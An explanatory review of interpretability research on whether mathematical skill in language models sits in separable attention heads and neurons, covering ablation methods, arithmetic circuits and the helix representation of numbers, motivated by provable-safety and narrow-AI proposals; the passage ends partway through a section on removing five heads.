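# Whether mathematical skill sits in separable parts of language models

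## What it would mean for mathematical skill to be a separate part

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a small piece of text) at a time, and the same network can draft letters, answer history questions and prove theorems. Researchers who work on localization try to find which internal parts a given ability depends on. For mathematics, they want to know whether some set of parts carries the skill, so that an engineer could cut it out and run it alone, or whether mathematics depends on parts that the model uses for everything. Part of the interest comes from AI safety. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed that powerful AI systems should have to supply proofs that their actions are safe, because a simple program can check a proof with little computation, even if the system that found it is untrustworthy. In *Safeguarded AI*,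 the current plan of a research programme at the British agency ARIA, Ammann likewise has AI agents search for proofs and certificates, which a small checker verifies. But the check covers only the proof, not what else the prover can do, and some provers today are general models. In Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), for example, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. A prover that could do little besides mathematics would leave less to worry about. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, argue more generally that narrow systems may have fewer dangerous capabilities and may be easier to understand and verify.

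### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers (32 in a mid-sized model such as Llama 3.1 8B). The running vector at each token position is called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the stream and adds the result to it, so an early layer's output can reach any later layer directly.

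Attention heads and MLP neurons do the writing. An attention head moves information from earlier tokens to the current one: it gives every earlier position a weight, takes the weighted sum of vectors derived from those positions, and adds the outcome to the stream. In the prompt "86 + 15 =", the vector at the equals sign starts out with no trace of either number, and heads have to fetch them. The MLP (short for multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and cannot see the others. It consists of thousands of neurons. In the simplest design, each neuron multiplies the stream by its own incoming weights, turns the total into a single number, the activation, and adds a fixed outgoing vector scaled by that number. Leaving out some normalization, one layer does this:

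new stream = old stream + Σ (head outputs) + Σ (activation × outgoing vector)

These experiments are possible because the model adds its components' outputs together, so an experimenter can drop one term from the sum and let the rest of the model run as before.

Models can also be divided into smaller or larger units. A weight is one of the billions of numbers inside heads and neurons, and an experimenter can set a single weight to zero while leaving the rest unchanged. Experts are larger units, found in mixture-of-experts models. These models replace the single MLP in a layer with many parallel MLPs, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. The choice of unit greatly changes the number of parts to examine. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 234 and 1,188 heads and whole MLP blocks in the models they studied, and between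 229,376 and 350,208 neurons.

Ordinary training does not force a skill to correspond to any of these units. Michaud and colleagues point to neurons that respond to many unrelated kinds of input, and to a proposed explanation called the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network with more features than neurons must spread each feature over many neurons, so each neuron helps represent many features. A skill could therefore be distinct in what it computes but have no set of neurons to itself, so whether it is separable depends on the kind of unit considered.

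### Which mathematics

"Mathematics" covers very different tasks. Arithmetic means computing an explicit operation such as 86 + 15, and a model can often answer in one token. A word problem presents a few such operations as a story, and the model has to work out which ones to do and in what order. The usual test is GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps each. Competition problems are harder mainly because the approach is difficult to find, since the calculations are mostly easy. The standard collection is MATH, which has 12,500 problems from high-school contests. Here, mathematical reasoning means choosing and ordering the steps, with calculation where a step needs it.

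Researchers often use MMLU, a multiple-choice test in 57 subjects from law to medicine, to see what else a model has lost. A few of the subjects are mathematical, so MMLU does not perfectly separate other abilities from mathematical skill. All of these tests are too easy for the strongest models of 2026, but localization studies still use them because these studies examine smaller open models whose internals anyone can alter.

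The safety proposals need formal proof, in which the model writes in a language such as Lean and a program checks every step. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes Lean as a programming language and proof assistant for exact definitions, statements and proofs. The check has limits: Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) recommends further tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code, and notes that Lean has had a soundness bug. Still, the method now works at scale. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that their AI agents wrote over three million lines of Lean proof about the encryption in the messaging app Signal. Very little of such work resembles 86 + 15, so even if a model had a separable part for adding two-digit numbers, extracting it would give an engineer little of the skill that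 formal proof requires.

### Necessity, selectivity and sufficiency

Call the part under study S. S is necessary for mathematics if removing it destroys the ability. It is selective if removing it leaves other abilities largely intact (several authors say "specific"). And it is sufficient if it still delivers the ability when the rest of the model is gone or neutralized. Some invented accuracies show how these can come apart:

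| State of the model | Word problems | General multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 80% | 70% |
| S removed | 15% | 69% |
| Random part of the same size removed | 78% | 69% |
| Everything except S removed | 0% | 25% |

S passes the test of necessity, since removing it lowers the word-problem score by 65 points, and the test of selectivity, since the other score barely changes. But S alone scores 25%, which is what guessing would score on questions with four options. Both results are possible if, for example, S consists of the heads that carry the second number of a sum to the place where the model computes the answer. Every sum would fail without those heads, but they couldn't do the addition on their own.

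Bair, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, located small sets of attention heads that mathematical performance depends on. In preliminary experiments, they also kept those heads and switched off most of the others. Performance was poor, and they call the heads necessary but not sufficient.

Necessity without selectivity is also common. Li and Subramani extracted circuits, meaning sets of components that account for a model's behaviour on a task, for addition and five other tasks in five models. When they built the circuits from attention heads and whole MLP blocks, removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit under one circuit-finding method, and by 5.4 points more under the other. The "addition circuit" was mostly components that any task would need.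 Circuits of single neurons were far more selective but less consistent across examples. For each example, Li and Subramani took the top 10% of units and measured what share of them recurred in at least half of the examples. The median share was 88.6% for heads and blocks but 3.9% for neurons, so a selective set of neurons may account for only a small part of what the model uses on any one problem.

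### Removing mathematics and removing everything else

Most of the evidence comes from removing mathematical skill from a model, which is the opposite of extracting a smaller model that can do mathematics. Removing five of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B, about 0.5%, leaves the other heads and every MLP working. Extraction would keep those five heads and delete the rest of the model, which the removal experiment did not test.

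Building a math-only model can go wrong in two ways. First, the model still has to read the question and write the answer, so it needs the parts that every task uses, and searches for task-specific parts leave those out on purpose. Bair and colleagues found a few "universal" heads whose loss damages many tasks, and filtered them out before listing the mathematical ones. Second, some parts may be redundant. If either of two parts can do a job, removing one does no harm, so neither looks necessary, and a builder who tests parts only by removing them one at a time will discard both.

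Claims of sufficiency also need a close look, because researchers' tests of it fall well short of extraction. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, studied simple facts such as the capital of France. They replaced the country's name with placeholder letters, so the prompt no longer identified the country, and then pasted in the activations that the located parts had produced on the original prompt. On one set of facts in one model, this recovered between 69% and 102% of the lost accuracy. This is good evidence that those parts carry the fact, but the rest of the model was still running and turned the fact into an answer.

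A stricter test measures faithfulness, which is how much of the full model's performance a circuit reproduces when all activity outside it is neutralized. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tabulates how earlier studies set up this test. The studies differ in which units they treat as parts, which token positions they intervene on and what they replace the neutralized activity with, so faithfulness scores from different papers may not measure the same thing.

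Michaud and colleagues tried something closer to extracting a skill, in this case predicting Python code. They removed MLP neurons, and in some runs whole dimensions of the residual stream, from the small model Llama-3.2-1B, starting with those they estimated to matter least for predicting Python. Performance on Python fell quickly, but a modest amount of further training on Python restored it. For a given amount of data, this worked better than training a small model from scratch. However, removing components at random gave the same results after a moderate amount of retraining. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to extract a skill by first locating it, because cutting and retraining can produce a decent specialist model even when the components to cut are chosen at random. Michaud and colleagues did not test what else their Python models could still do, so it is unknown how narrow the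 models were, and they note that their method of choosing neurons was simple. For mathematics, a successful small model is evidence of localization only if the located part does better than a random part of equal size after the same retraining.

### Ways of switching a part off

Ablation means switching off a part of a model to see what the model can no longer do. The result depends on what replaces the part's output. Zero ablation replaces it with zero, mean ablation with its average over a reference set of prompts, and replacement ablation (also called "resampling" or "patching") with the part's output on another specific prompt.

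*Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, sets out the difference between the first two by splitting a head's output into a constant and a varying piece:

output on prompt x = μ + δ(x)

Here μ is the average over the reference set and δ(x) is what is specific to this prompt. Zero ablation removes both, while mean ablation removes only δ(x). If later layers depend on μ always being present, zeroing the head gives them inputs unlike any they received in training, and the model may fail for that reason alone. Zero ablation can therefore exaggerate a part's importance. Mean ablation can understate it, and the versions that were practical in *Thinking Sparks!* often could not distinguish one group of heads from another.

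Replacement is the most delicate of these methods. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) paired problems such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and gave selected neurons the activations from the other problem. This preserves whatever the two prompts share, including that both add two-digit numbers. The method therefore picks out neurons that track the particular numbers and the answer, but misses neurons that do the same thing on every sum, even if they are essential for addition.

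The choice of ablation method sometimes matters little. Han and colleagues got similar results with zero and mean ablation. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), examples in the prompt teach the model to give answers that are one too high, such as 3 + 3 = 7. Removing a set of heads returned the model to ordinary addition under zero, mean and replacement ablation. The methods are not interchangeable for extraction, though. Zeroing a part's output is the same as deleting the part. Mean ablation replaces the output with a constant, which an engineer could store in place of the part using almost no memory. Replacement ablation needs an activation from running the full model on a second prompt, so it can't be used once the full model has been discarded.

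Any ablation removes capacity, and a smaller model is usually a worse one, so a fall in accuracy needs a baseline. Li and Subramani compare each circuit with a random set of components outside it, matched in number and in type, and define necessity as

(accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) ÷ accuracy of the intact model

For the invented table above, this gives (78 − 15) ÷ 80, or about 0.79. If the random removal had also brought word problems down to 15%, the score would be zero, and the 65-point fall would not be specific to S.

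Even with a good random control, word problems may simply be fragile, so that damage to any important part of the model hurts them first. Neuropsychologists faced the same problem with brain-injured patients and addressed it by looking for a double dissociation, in which one injury impairs skill A and spares skill B, and another impairs B and spares A. Fragility could explain either finding alone but not both. Han and colleagues took a similar approach. For each of 46 tasks, they removed the neurons that mattered for it and tested the model on all the others. They could then compare, for example, how much removing the mathematics neurons hurt grammar with how much removing the grammar neurons hurt mathematics. A double dissociation is strong evidence that two skills depend on different parts, but it shows only that each part is necessary for one skill and not the other. Both skills may also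 depend on many other parts of the model that neither experiment touched.

### When damage to writing looks like damage to mathematics

Researchers usually score GSM8K by having the model write out a full solution and checking the final number. They usually score MMLU without having the model write anything, by picking the offered answer to which it assigns the highest probability. If an ablation left mathematical skill intact but gave each token a 1% chance of derailing the text for good, a one-token answer would be unaffected 99% of the time, but a 150-token solution only about 22% of the time (0.99^150). Mathematics scores would fall sharply while general-knowledge scores barely changed, so the ablated part would look like a mathematics module.

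Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *The Benchmark Illusion*, found this kind of effect by asking the same factual, non-mathematical questions in both formats and in several languages. They deleted half the weights of Qwen3-8B and retested it on questions it had previously answered correctly in both formats. For 39% of these in Swahili, and 12% in English, the damaged model could no longer produce the answer but still picked it from a list. In most of these cases, the answer had slipped a few places down the ranking of likely next words. Across languages, accuracy in open answers fell from 46.9% to 37.8%, while the share of questions that the model got right at least once in ten random tries fell only from 57.0% to 56.3%. Judging by the written answers alone would therefore overstate how much knowledge the model had lost.

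Removing layers can make a model worse at arithmetic itself, not just at writing out long solutions. Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, removed a quarter of the layers from a Llama model and retrained it on answers that the intact model had written. It recovered nearly 90% of its original score on multiple-choice tests, but only 63.4% on tasks that require writing, including GSM8K. To test whether the writing caused the difference, they removed single layers and gave the model 200 small sums such as (7 + 5) − 6, checking only the first token of the answer. Accuracy still dropped substantially when the missing layer came from near the middle of the network. Since the model didn't have to write a long solution, the drop shows that it had become worse at arithmetic.

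A one-token test of this sort is the simplest safeguard, and Bair and colleagues use something close to it. Alongside GSM8K, they include plain arithmetic questions, which they score by likelihood, as they do MMLU. This protects the claim about calculation but not claims about multi-step reasoning, because the model has to write out its steps. For multi-step reasoning, the fair comparison is a non-mathematical task with answers of similar length.

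Multiple-choice tests can also mislead. In the two smallest Llama models they examined, Bair and colleagues found that removing a single attention head reduced scores to chance on MMLU and on a test of hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, but barely changed scores on three other general benchmarks. One head is unlikely to hold the model's knowledge of law, medicine and chemistry, and Bair and colleagues suspect that it handles the question format. Elhelo and colleagues found that format matters even for single facts. For the same fact, they could locate one set of heads and neurons that the model needs to answer an open question and another that it needs to pick the answer from a list. Deleting either set left the model largely able to answer the other kind of question.

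## The neurons and heads that compute simple sums

Arithmetic with two numbers is the easiest kind to localize, because a model can answer without writing out intermediate steps. Llama 3 models encode every whole number up to 999 as a single token, so the prompt "226 − 68 =" is four tokens long and its answer is one token.

The broad outline of how models compute simple sums dates from 2023, when Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan intervened on the model's internal activity to trace how information flows from the prompt to the answer (*A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*). Yu and Ananiadou (2024) summarize the finding in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*: early MLPs process the numbers and the operator at their positions in the prompt, attention layers carry this information to the last position,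 and MLPs pick up information about the result. Later work has confirmed this outline in several models and identified the heads and neurons involved.

### Heads that fetch the numbers

*Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) searches LLaMA2-7B for the attention heads involved in simple sums. The researchers paired sentences such as "42 plus 34 is equal to" with versions that contain no sum, such as "42 nothing 34 is equal to". They then replaced each head's activity, one head at a time, with its activity from the version without a sum, and measured how far the score of the right answer fell. Fewer than 5% of the heads mattered much, and most of these sat between layers 12 and 17. Some attend mainly to the two numbers and others to the operator, whether it appears as "+" or as "plus". Disabling the important heads cut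 accuracy by around 70%, while disabling random heads changed it by no more than about 2%.

Yu and Ananiadou zeroed each of the 1,024 heads in the original Llama-7B, one at a time. For 976 of them, accuracy barely changed. But without one head in layer 17, accuracy on two-digit addition fell from 96.8% to 42.9%, and on subtraction from 94.4% to 72.3%. A head in layer 14 mattered mostly for division, where accuracy fell from 51.4% to 13.8% without it, while accuracy on addition was still 92.5%. They concluded that these heads store memorized one-digit facts such as 3 + 5 = 8. Their evidence is that accuracy fell about equally on sums with and without carrying, and that neurons promoting the answer became much less active once the head was removed. For "3+5=", the activation of the most important such neuron dropped from 6.21 to 0.95. However, the activation would drop just as much if the head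 only passed on one of the numbers and the neuron needed that number as input.

Evidence from a newer model suggests that attention heads deliver the numbers and the operator but don't do the arithmetic. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, found three heads in Llama 3 8B that matter for all four operators. At the last position, a head in layer 16 attends to the first number, one in layer 15 to the second number and one in layer 2 to the operator. To check what these heads carry, Nikankin and colleagues blocked earlier tokens from passing any information to the token that each head reads. This made no difference to the circuit's performance, so each head carries information about one token only. A head with access to only one of the two numbers cannot add them, so the arithmetic happens elsewhere.

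With all the MLPs left in place, six attention heads reproduced 96% to 98% of the full model's performance on addition, subtraction and division. Multiplication took 20 heads to reach 90%.

### Neurons with narrow rules

In "226 − 68 =", the first MLP processes each number separately and adds facts about it to the residual stream. Nikankin and colleagues describe one neuron that fires for numbers above 100, such as 226, and another that fires for numbers ending in 8, such as 68. The heads then copy information about both numbers and the minus sign to the position of the equals sign. Nikankin and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to read the answer off the stream at every layer and position. The classifiers succeeded only at the last position, and only from layer 16 on. Nearly all the important components in those layers are MLPs, so the MLPs must be producing the answer.

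Most neurons in the later layers contribute little to the answer. Nikankin and colleagues replaced each neuron's activation with its activation on another sum, such as "21 + 17 =", and ranked the neurons by the effect on the answer. Faithfulness remained high when they kept only the top 200 in each layer from 16 on, roughly 1.5% of the total, and fixed the others in those layers at their average activations.

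When they plotted each neuron's activation against the two numbers in the prompt, many of the plots showed patterns that a person can recognize. A neuron might fire when the result lies in a certain range, when a number leaves a certain remainder, when a digit has a certain value, or when both numbers are equal. Many of these neurons also raise the scores of the answers that fit their rule. One neuron in layer 24 fires for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and so for 226 − 68. The table combines it with two digit rules, of a kind that Nikankin and colleagues also found, to show how narrow rules can single out an answer:

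| Rule | 148 | 156 | 158 | 168 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result is between 150 and 180 | | + | + | + |
| Result ends in 8 | + | | + | + |
| Tens digit of the result is 5 | | + | + | |
| Number of rules that raise the score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 |

No single rule identifies 158, but it is the only candidate that all three boost. In the real model, many more neurons contribute, and they boost answers by different amounts. Neurons that respond to only one of the numbers, for example when the first is even, often add information that later neurons can use instead of boosting particular answers themselves. Nikankin and colleagues call the whole collection a "bag of heuristics" and argue that it is neither a general algorithm nor a memorized table of sums.

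They tested whether the rules do what their names suggest by zeroing all the neurons with a given rule. Accuracy on sums to which the rule applies fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and it usually fell less on other sums. The model still got most of the sums right, which fits the idea that several rules support each answer. When they instead zeroed neurons drawn from all the rules that apply to a particular sum, accuracy fell much further than when they zeroed the same number of neurons with rules that don't apply. The same pattern held in Pythia-6.9B, an open model with public checkpoints, from the earliest checkpoint that was any good at arithmetic to the end of training. The rules seem to build up gradually from early on, with no sign that they replaced some other method.

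In *Fine-Grained Manipulation of Arithmetic Neurons*, Du, Zheng and colleagues (2025) zeroed 320 neurons in Llama 3 8B, and accuracy on addition fell from 92.0% to 0.3%. Zeroing 320 random neurons left it at 92.1%. They could also make the model give a chosen wrong answer. To turn 120 + 16 = 136 into 137, they silenced the neurons most associated with results ending in 6 and set those for results ending in 7 to their usual activation for such results. With 50 neurons for each digit, this worked in 81.4% of cases for the last digit and 68.1% for the tens digit. This is better evidence of what these neurons do than a drop in accuracy, since only the right neurons should produce a particular error.

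It is less certain that each neuron has its own rule. Nikankin and colleagues labelled 91% of the important neurons, but they chose from a long list of ranges, remainders and digit patterns, and accepted a label if it fitted 60% of a neuron's strongest prompts. Du and colleagues used the same matching method with only the digits of the result as possible rules, and could label just 66 of their 320 neurons. Yet a simple classifier using all 320 neurons together identified each digit of the result with over 90% accuracy. The neurons as a group clearly carry information about the digits, but much of it seems to lie in combinations of neurons.

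It is also unclear how separate the four operations are. In their appendix, Nikankin and colleagues give the average overlap between two operators' important neurons as 54%, defined as the number of neurons on both operators' lists divided by the number on at least one. With 3,200 neurons on each list, two operators share about 2,240, or 70% of each list. The paper also says that roughly 45% of each operator's important neurons are unique to it, but this figure appears to be the share of the combined list that belongs to only one of the two operators. Because of this overlap, cutting out the neurons for addition would also remove most of those for subtraction, so arithmetic as a whole is a more natural part than any single operation.

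### How much of the model the neurons can replace

The experiment behind the figure of two hundred neurons per layer left much of the model intact. Nikankin and colleagues fixed neurons at their averages only from layer 16 on and kept the earlier MLPs whole. In a separate test, about 1% of the first MLP's neurons also proved sufficient. They computed the averages over arithmetic prompts, so the neurons outside the circuit still supplied whatever all such prompts have in common. Their faithfulness measure compares the right answer's score with the highest score of any token, so it can be close to 1 even if a wrong answer scores slightly higher.

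In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) left 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, unchanged in GPT-J, an older open model, and fixed the rest at their average values. They tested the model on sums it had solved when intact, and it still solved 80% of them.

Yu and Ananiadou went further and permanently removed the unneeded neurons from layers 17 to 31 of Llama-7B. They identified the 500 most important neurons for each one-digit problem in the four operations and deleted all others in those layers, leaving about 5%. After a little fine-tuning, the pruned model scored 82.3% on two-digit arithmetic. The intact model reached 89.3% with the same fine-tuning and 62.9% without it.

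In the control that matters most for extraction, Yu and Ananiadou kept equally many neurons chosen at random, and the model reached only 17.1% after fine-tuning. Michaud and colleagues had found that random pruning worked just as well for Python code once they retrained the model, but for arithmetic, locating the right neurons seems to help. One likely reason is that Yu and Ananiadou fine-tuned only a small set of added weights in one layer, which could hardly rebuild a missing skill. The pruned model also still had every attention head and all of its first 17 MLPs.

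### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark describe addition quite differently. They studied how GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B represent the numbers from 0 to 99, and found that nine quantities capture most of what the models use for addition. For a number *a*, they write the residual stream at its token as

h(a) = C · [a, cos(2πa/2), sin(2πa/2), cos(2πa/5), sin(2πa/5), cos(2πa/10), sin(2πa/10), cos(2πa/100), sin(2πa/100)]

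where C is a matrix of coefficients fitted to the model. The first entry grows steadily with *a*. Each cosine and sine pair places *a* on a circle that repeats after 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps. On the circle of 10, for example, 6, 16 and 86 all sit at the same point, so this circle encodes the last digit. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, and Kantamneni and Tegmark call their version with four circles a generalized helix.

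To test whether GPT-J uses this structure, researchers took a prompt with a different first number and pasted in the fitted helix for the original number. This raised the score of the original answer by 7.21, compared with 8.34 when they pasted in the full activity and 6.13 when they used the best nine dimensions from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method.

Adding two numbers on a circle means adding their angles. For 86 + 15, the circle of 10 has 86 at 216 degrees and 15 at 180 degrees. They add up to 396 degrees, or one full turn plus 36 degrees, which is the position of the digit 1. On the circle of 100, 309.6 and 54 degrees add up to a full turn plus 3.6 degrees, the position of 01. The entry that grows steadily with the number then separates 101 from 1. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the "Clock" algorithm, a name from earlier work on small networks. In GPT-J,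 they find that attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, move the two helices to the last position. The MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and those in layers 19 to 27 turn it into scores for the possible answers.

GPT-J's mistakes fit this explanation. When it answers a sum with a wrong number, more than 70% of those answers are off by exactly 10, which we would expect if the last digit came from a circle and the model had trouble distinguishing numbers that share that digit. Kantamneni and Tegmark also suggest that a model might use circles because a straight line alone is too imprecise. When they simulated addition using only a line fitted to GPT-J's number representations, small errors added up and fewer than 20% of sums up to 100 came out right, while GPT-J itself gets more than 80% right.

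The two accounts conflict less than their titles suggest. Nikankin and colleagues describe what single neurons respond to, while Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the form of the numbers those neurons receive. A neuron that takes its input from the circle of 10 will fire for results with a certain last digit, and one that uses the circle of 100 will fire for a range of results, so neurons using the helix would look much like a bag of heuristics. Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted the inputs of GPT-J's most important neurons with waves of the same four periods, and the fitted inputs gave about 75% of the performance of the real inputs.

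The results of Du and colleagues also fit a circular arrangement of digits. Changing a final 0 into a 1 worked in 98.6% of cases and changing it into a 9 in 93.4%, but changing it into a 4 or a 5 worked in only 29.9% and 37.4%. On a circle 9 is next to 0, even though it is the furthest digit from 0 on a line. Du and colleagues suspect a link with the helix but did not test it.

Researchers still dispute whether the model has a general method for adding. The Clock algorithm would be a general method, since the same rotation works for every pair of numbers. But Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate its central step in the model, which combines the helices for *a* and *b* into the helix for *a* + *b*. They suspect that this step uses identities such as cos(a + b) = cos(a)cos(b) − sin(a)sin(b), but a large enough collection of narrow rules might produce the same result. They also found that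 the helix for the sum explains less in Llama 3.1 8B, and think this model probably uses modified algorithms. This weakens the case for the Clock algorithm in the model family where Nikankin and colleagues have their best evidence.

Newer models may rely even less on the helix. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) studied Gemma 4 12B, which writes numbers one digit at a time. Near the end of the network, they found 22 directions in the residual stream that largely control the answer. When they replaced one sum's values along these directions with another's, the model usually output the other sum's answer. The 11 directions most like the circles accounted for only 23% of this effect, compared with 84% in Llama 3.1 8B. Directions learned from addition kept 77% of their effect when applied to subtraction, so the model represents the results of both operations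 in largely the same form. This fits the large overlap between the operators' neurons in Llama 3.

The helix is a property of the residual stream, which every layer reads, so an engineer cannot extract it the way one can extract neurons. The neurons that add also could not work without the earlier layers that put the numbers into this form.

### Symbols, words and code

Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested whether the neurons work beyond bare sums like 86 + 15 by giving three Llama 3 models the same calculations as symbols, Python code and one-step word problems. They ranked the neurons separately for each format, from layer 16 on in Llama 3 8B, and looked at which ones ranked highly in all three. The overlap was greatest for the top 50 to 100 neurons per layer and shrank as they included more. There appears to be a small core of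 neurons common to all three formats, with others that depend more on the format.

They then tested this core alone by fixing all the other late neurons at their averages. A common core drawn from lists of about 100 to 500 neurons per layer for each format restored nearly full faithfulness on addition and subtraction. Multiplication and division needed more neurons. Removing the core caused a rapid loss in every format, while removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

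Models often solve a calculation in one format and fail it in another. Llama 3 8B, for example, got 96.9% of multiplications right when they were written as code, 75.4% as symbols and 65.3% as word problems. Naganna and colleagues took calculations that the model had solved as code or as a word problem but failed as symbols, and copied the core neurons' activations from the successful attempt into the failed one. With the core taken from the top 50 or so neurons per layer, this repaired more than 97% of the failures in addition and subtraction. It repaired 80% to 85% of the failures in multiplication. In division, it repaired about 90% when the activations came from word problems, but results were less consistent when they came from code. Copying the activations of random neurons repaired almost none of the failures.

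They conclude that failures in one format come from the state of a common circuit rather than from a separate circuit. The evidence that the formats share a circuit is convincing, because the copied activations clearly mean the same thing in both. But these neurons sit late in the model, where their activations largely encode the answer, so copying them may only transfer the finished answer. The original failure could still come from an earlier part of the model that works differently for each format.

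Naganna and colleagues left all attention heads and early layers intact. They cite Mamidanna and colleagues (2025), who found a small set of attention connections that carries the numbers in direct sums but fails on word problems and code. All three formats may therefore use the same neurons to calculate but different attention heads to bring the numbers to those neurons.

The neurons also don't behave identically in each format. Naganna and colleagues assigned rules to the core neurons using the method of Nikankin and colleagues, and on average only 30.6% of them had exactly the same set of rule types in all three formats. For addition, the figure was 53.9%. The average overlap between a neuron's rule types in two formats, a looser measure, was 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, far above chance.

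### Addition in text that is not about mathematics

The same parts also seem to handle sums in ordinary text. Given "The war lasted 5 years from 1723 to 172", LLaMA2-7B continued with 8, but after Zhang and colleagues removed the important heads, it continued with 3.

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), by Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, examines this reuse more closely by tracing how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024, adds 36 and 59. The study analysed features, Anthropic's term for interpretable concepts located inside the model, instead of neurons. It found two parallel pathways. One estimates the rough size of the sum, somewhere in the low nineties. The other works out the last digit with features that act like entries in a table. One of these features fires when the numbers end in 6 and 9, and favours answers that end in 5. Together, the two pathways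 give 95. They resemble the range rules and digit rules in Llama 3, another company's model, which were found with a different method.

The features in the table also fire in text that contains no explicit sum. In a reference to a journal article, for example, the model can predict the year of publication by adding the volume number to the year the journal began. This reuse counts against a clean separation between mathematics and everything else, because deleting the features would make the model worse at completing references, dates and tables of measurements. It is less of a problem for someone who wants to keep the features and discard the rest, since they still do addition in all these places.

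Nikankin and colleagues tested only arithmetic prompts, so their results can't show whether the neurons in Llama 3 also do something other than arithmetic. A fine-tuning experiment by Zhang and colleagues gives limited evidence about the heads. They trained only the 32 most important heads of LLaMA2-7B on mathematical problems, and its score on GSM8K rose from 14.6% to 27.4%, while MMLU stayed at about 46%. Training the whole model on the same problems raised GSM8K to 24.6% but lowered MMLU to 40.5%. MMLU may have held steady in the first case because the heads matter little for general knowledge, but training any other 32 heads might also have left it unharmed, since they make up only about 1% of the model's weights.

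## Removing five attention heads

Most experiments on how models add numbers used short sums, so they can't show how much a word problem depends on the same parts, or what else would fail without those parts. To study both questions, Bair and colleagues searched three Llama and three Qwen models for the attention heads that matter most for GSM8K, removed the top five by setting their outputs to zero, and retested the models on mathematics and on general benchmarks. They ran similar searches for programming, swearing and rhyming.

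### Searching with random groups of heads

Bair and colleagues needed only 100 rounds of testing to find five important heads among the 1,024 in Llama 3.1 8B, because they switched off about 20 heads at a time. Their method comes from compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing that reconstructs a signal from a few measurements when most of its entries are close to zero. Removing each head in turn, deleting the one whose loss does the most damage, and repeating the process until five are gone would take 5,120 rounds.

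In each round, they switched off a random 2% of the heads and recorded the model's accuracy on 100 problems. They balanced the groups so that every head was off in about the same number of rounds, which here means about two. A form of regression called the Lasso then estimated the effect of each head:

x̂ = argmin over x of (1/2M) · ‖y − (β₀ + Φx)‖² + λ · ‖x‖₁

y lists the accuracies from the M rounds, and β₀ is the accuracy of the intact model. Φ is a table with a row for each round and a column for each head, containing a 1 where the head was off and a 0 where it was on. The unknown x lists how much accuracy changes when each head is removed. The first term is small when adding these effects to β₀ gives accuracies close to the measured ones. The second term is the sum of the effects' absolute values, multiplied by a constant λ, and it penalizes solutions with many or large effects.

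Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has six heads, scores 80% when intact, and goes through four rounds:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 50% |
| 2, 4, 5 | 50% |
| 1, 4, 6 | 80% |
| 3, 5, 6 | 80% |

Four measurements can't determine six effects without a further assumption. The scores fit if removing head 2 lowers the score by 30 points and removing the other heads does nothing. They fit just as well if removing each of heads 1, 3, 4 and 5 lowers the score by 15 points and removing head 6 raises it by 30. The absolute values of the effects add up to 30 in the first explanation and 90 in the second, so the Lasso selects head 2.

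This works only if few heads matter for the task (the sparsity assumption) and if removing several heads lowers accuracy by about the sum of their separate effects (the additivity assumption). Backup heads violate additivity. If heads 1 and 4 could each replace the other, accuracy would fall only in the third round, when both are removed, and the regression would have to assign that loss to heads that are harmless to remove alone.

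Additivity seems to be good enough for finding a handful of heads to remove. Bair and colleagues compared their search with *ProxySPEX* (2025), a method that also models interactions between heads. Removing the five heads ProxySPEX found lowered the GSM8K score by 41.9 points, and removing the five from their own search lowered it by 41.1. The comparison wasn't quite even, because ProxySPEX got more rounds but searched only three layers.

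The lists are less stable than the losses. With 100 rounds, on average only a third of the top five heads matched the top five found by removing heads one at a time. But L16H21 (head 21 in layer 16, counting from zero) and L15H13 appear in every list that Bair and colleagues give for mathematics in Llama 3.1 8B, whatever the search method.

### What the models lost

The general score in this table is the average of MMLU and three other tests, which cover science questions, yes-or-no questions about a passage, and choosing the most likely continuation of a text. The share of the GSM8K score lost is the loss in points divided by the intact model's score.

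| Model | Heads | GSM8K, intact | Points lost | Share lost | General points lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 32.9% | 22.8 | 69% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 672 | 65.7% | 40.8 | 62% | 1.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 78.5% | 40.6 | 52% | 1.0 |
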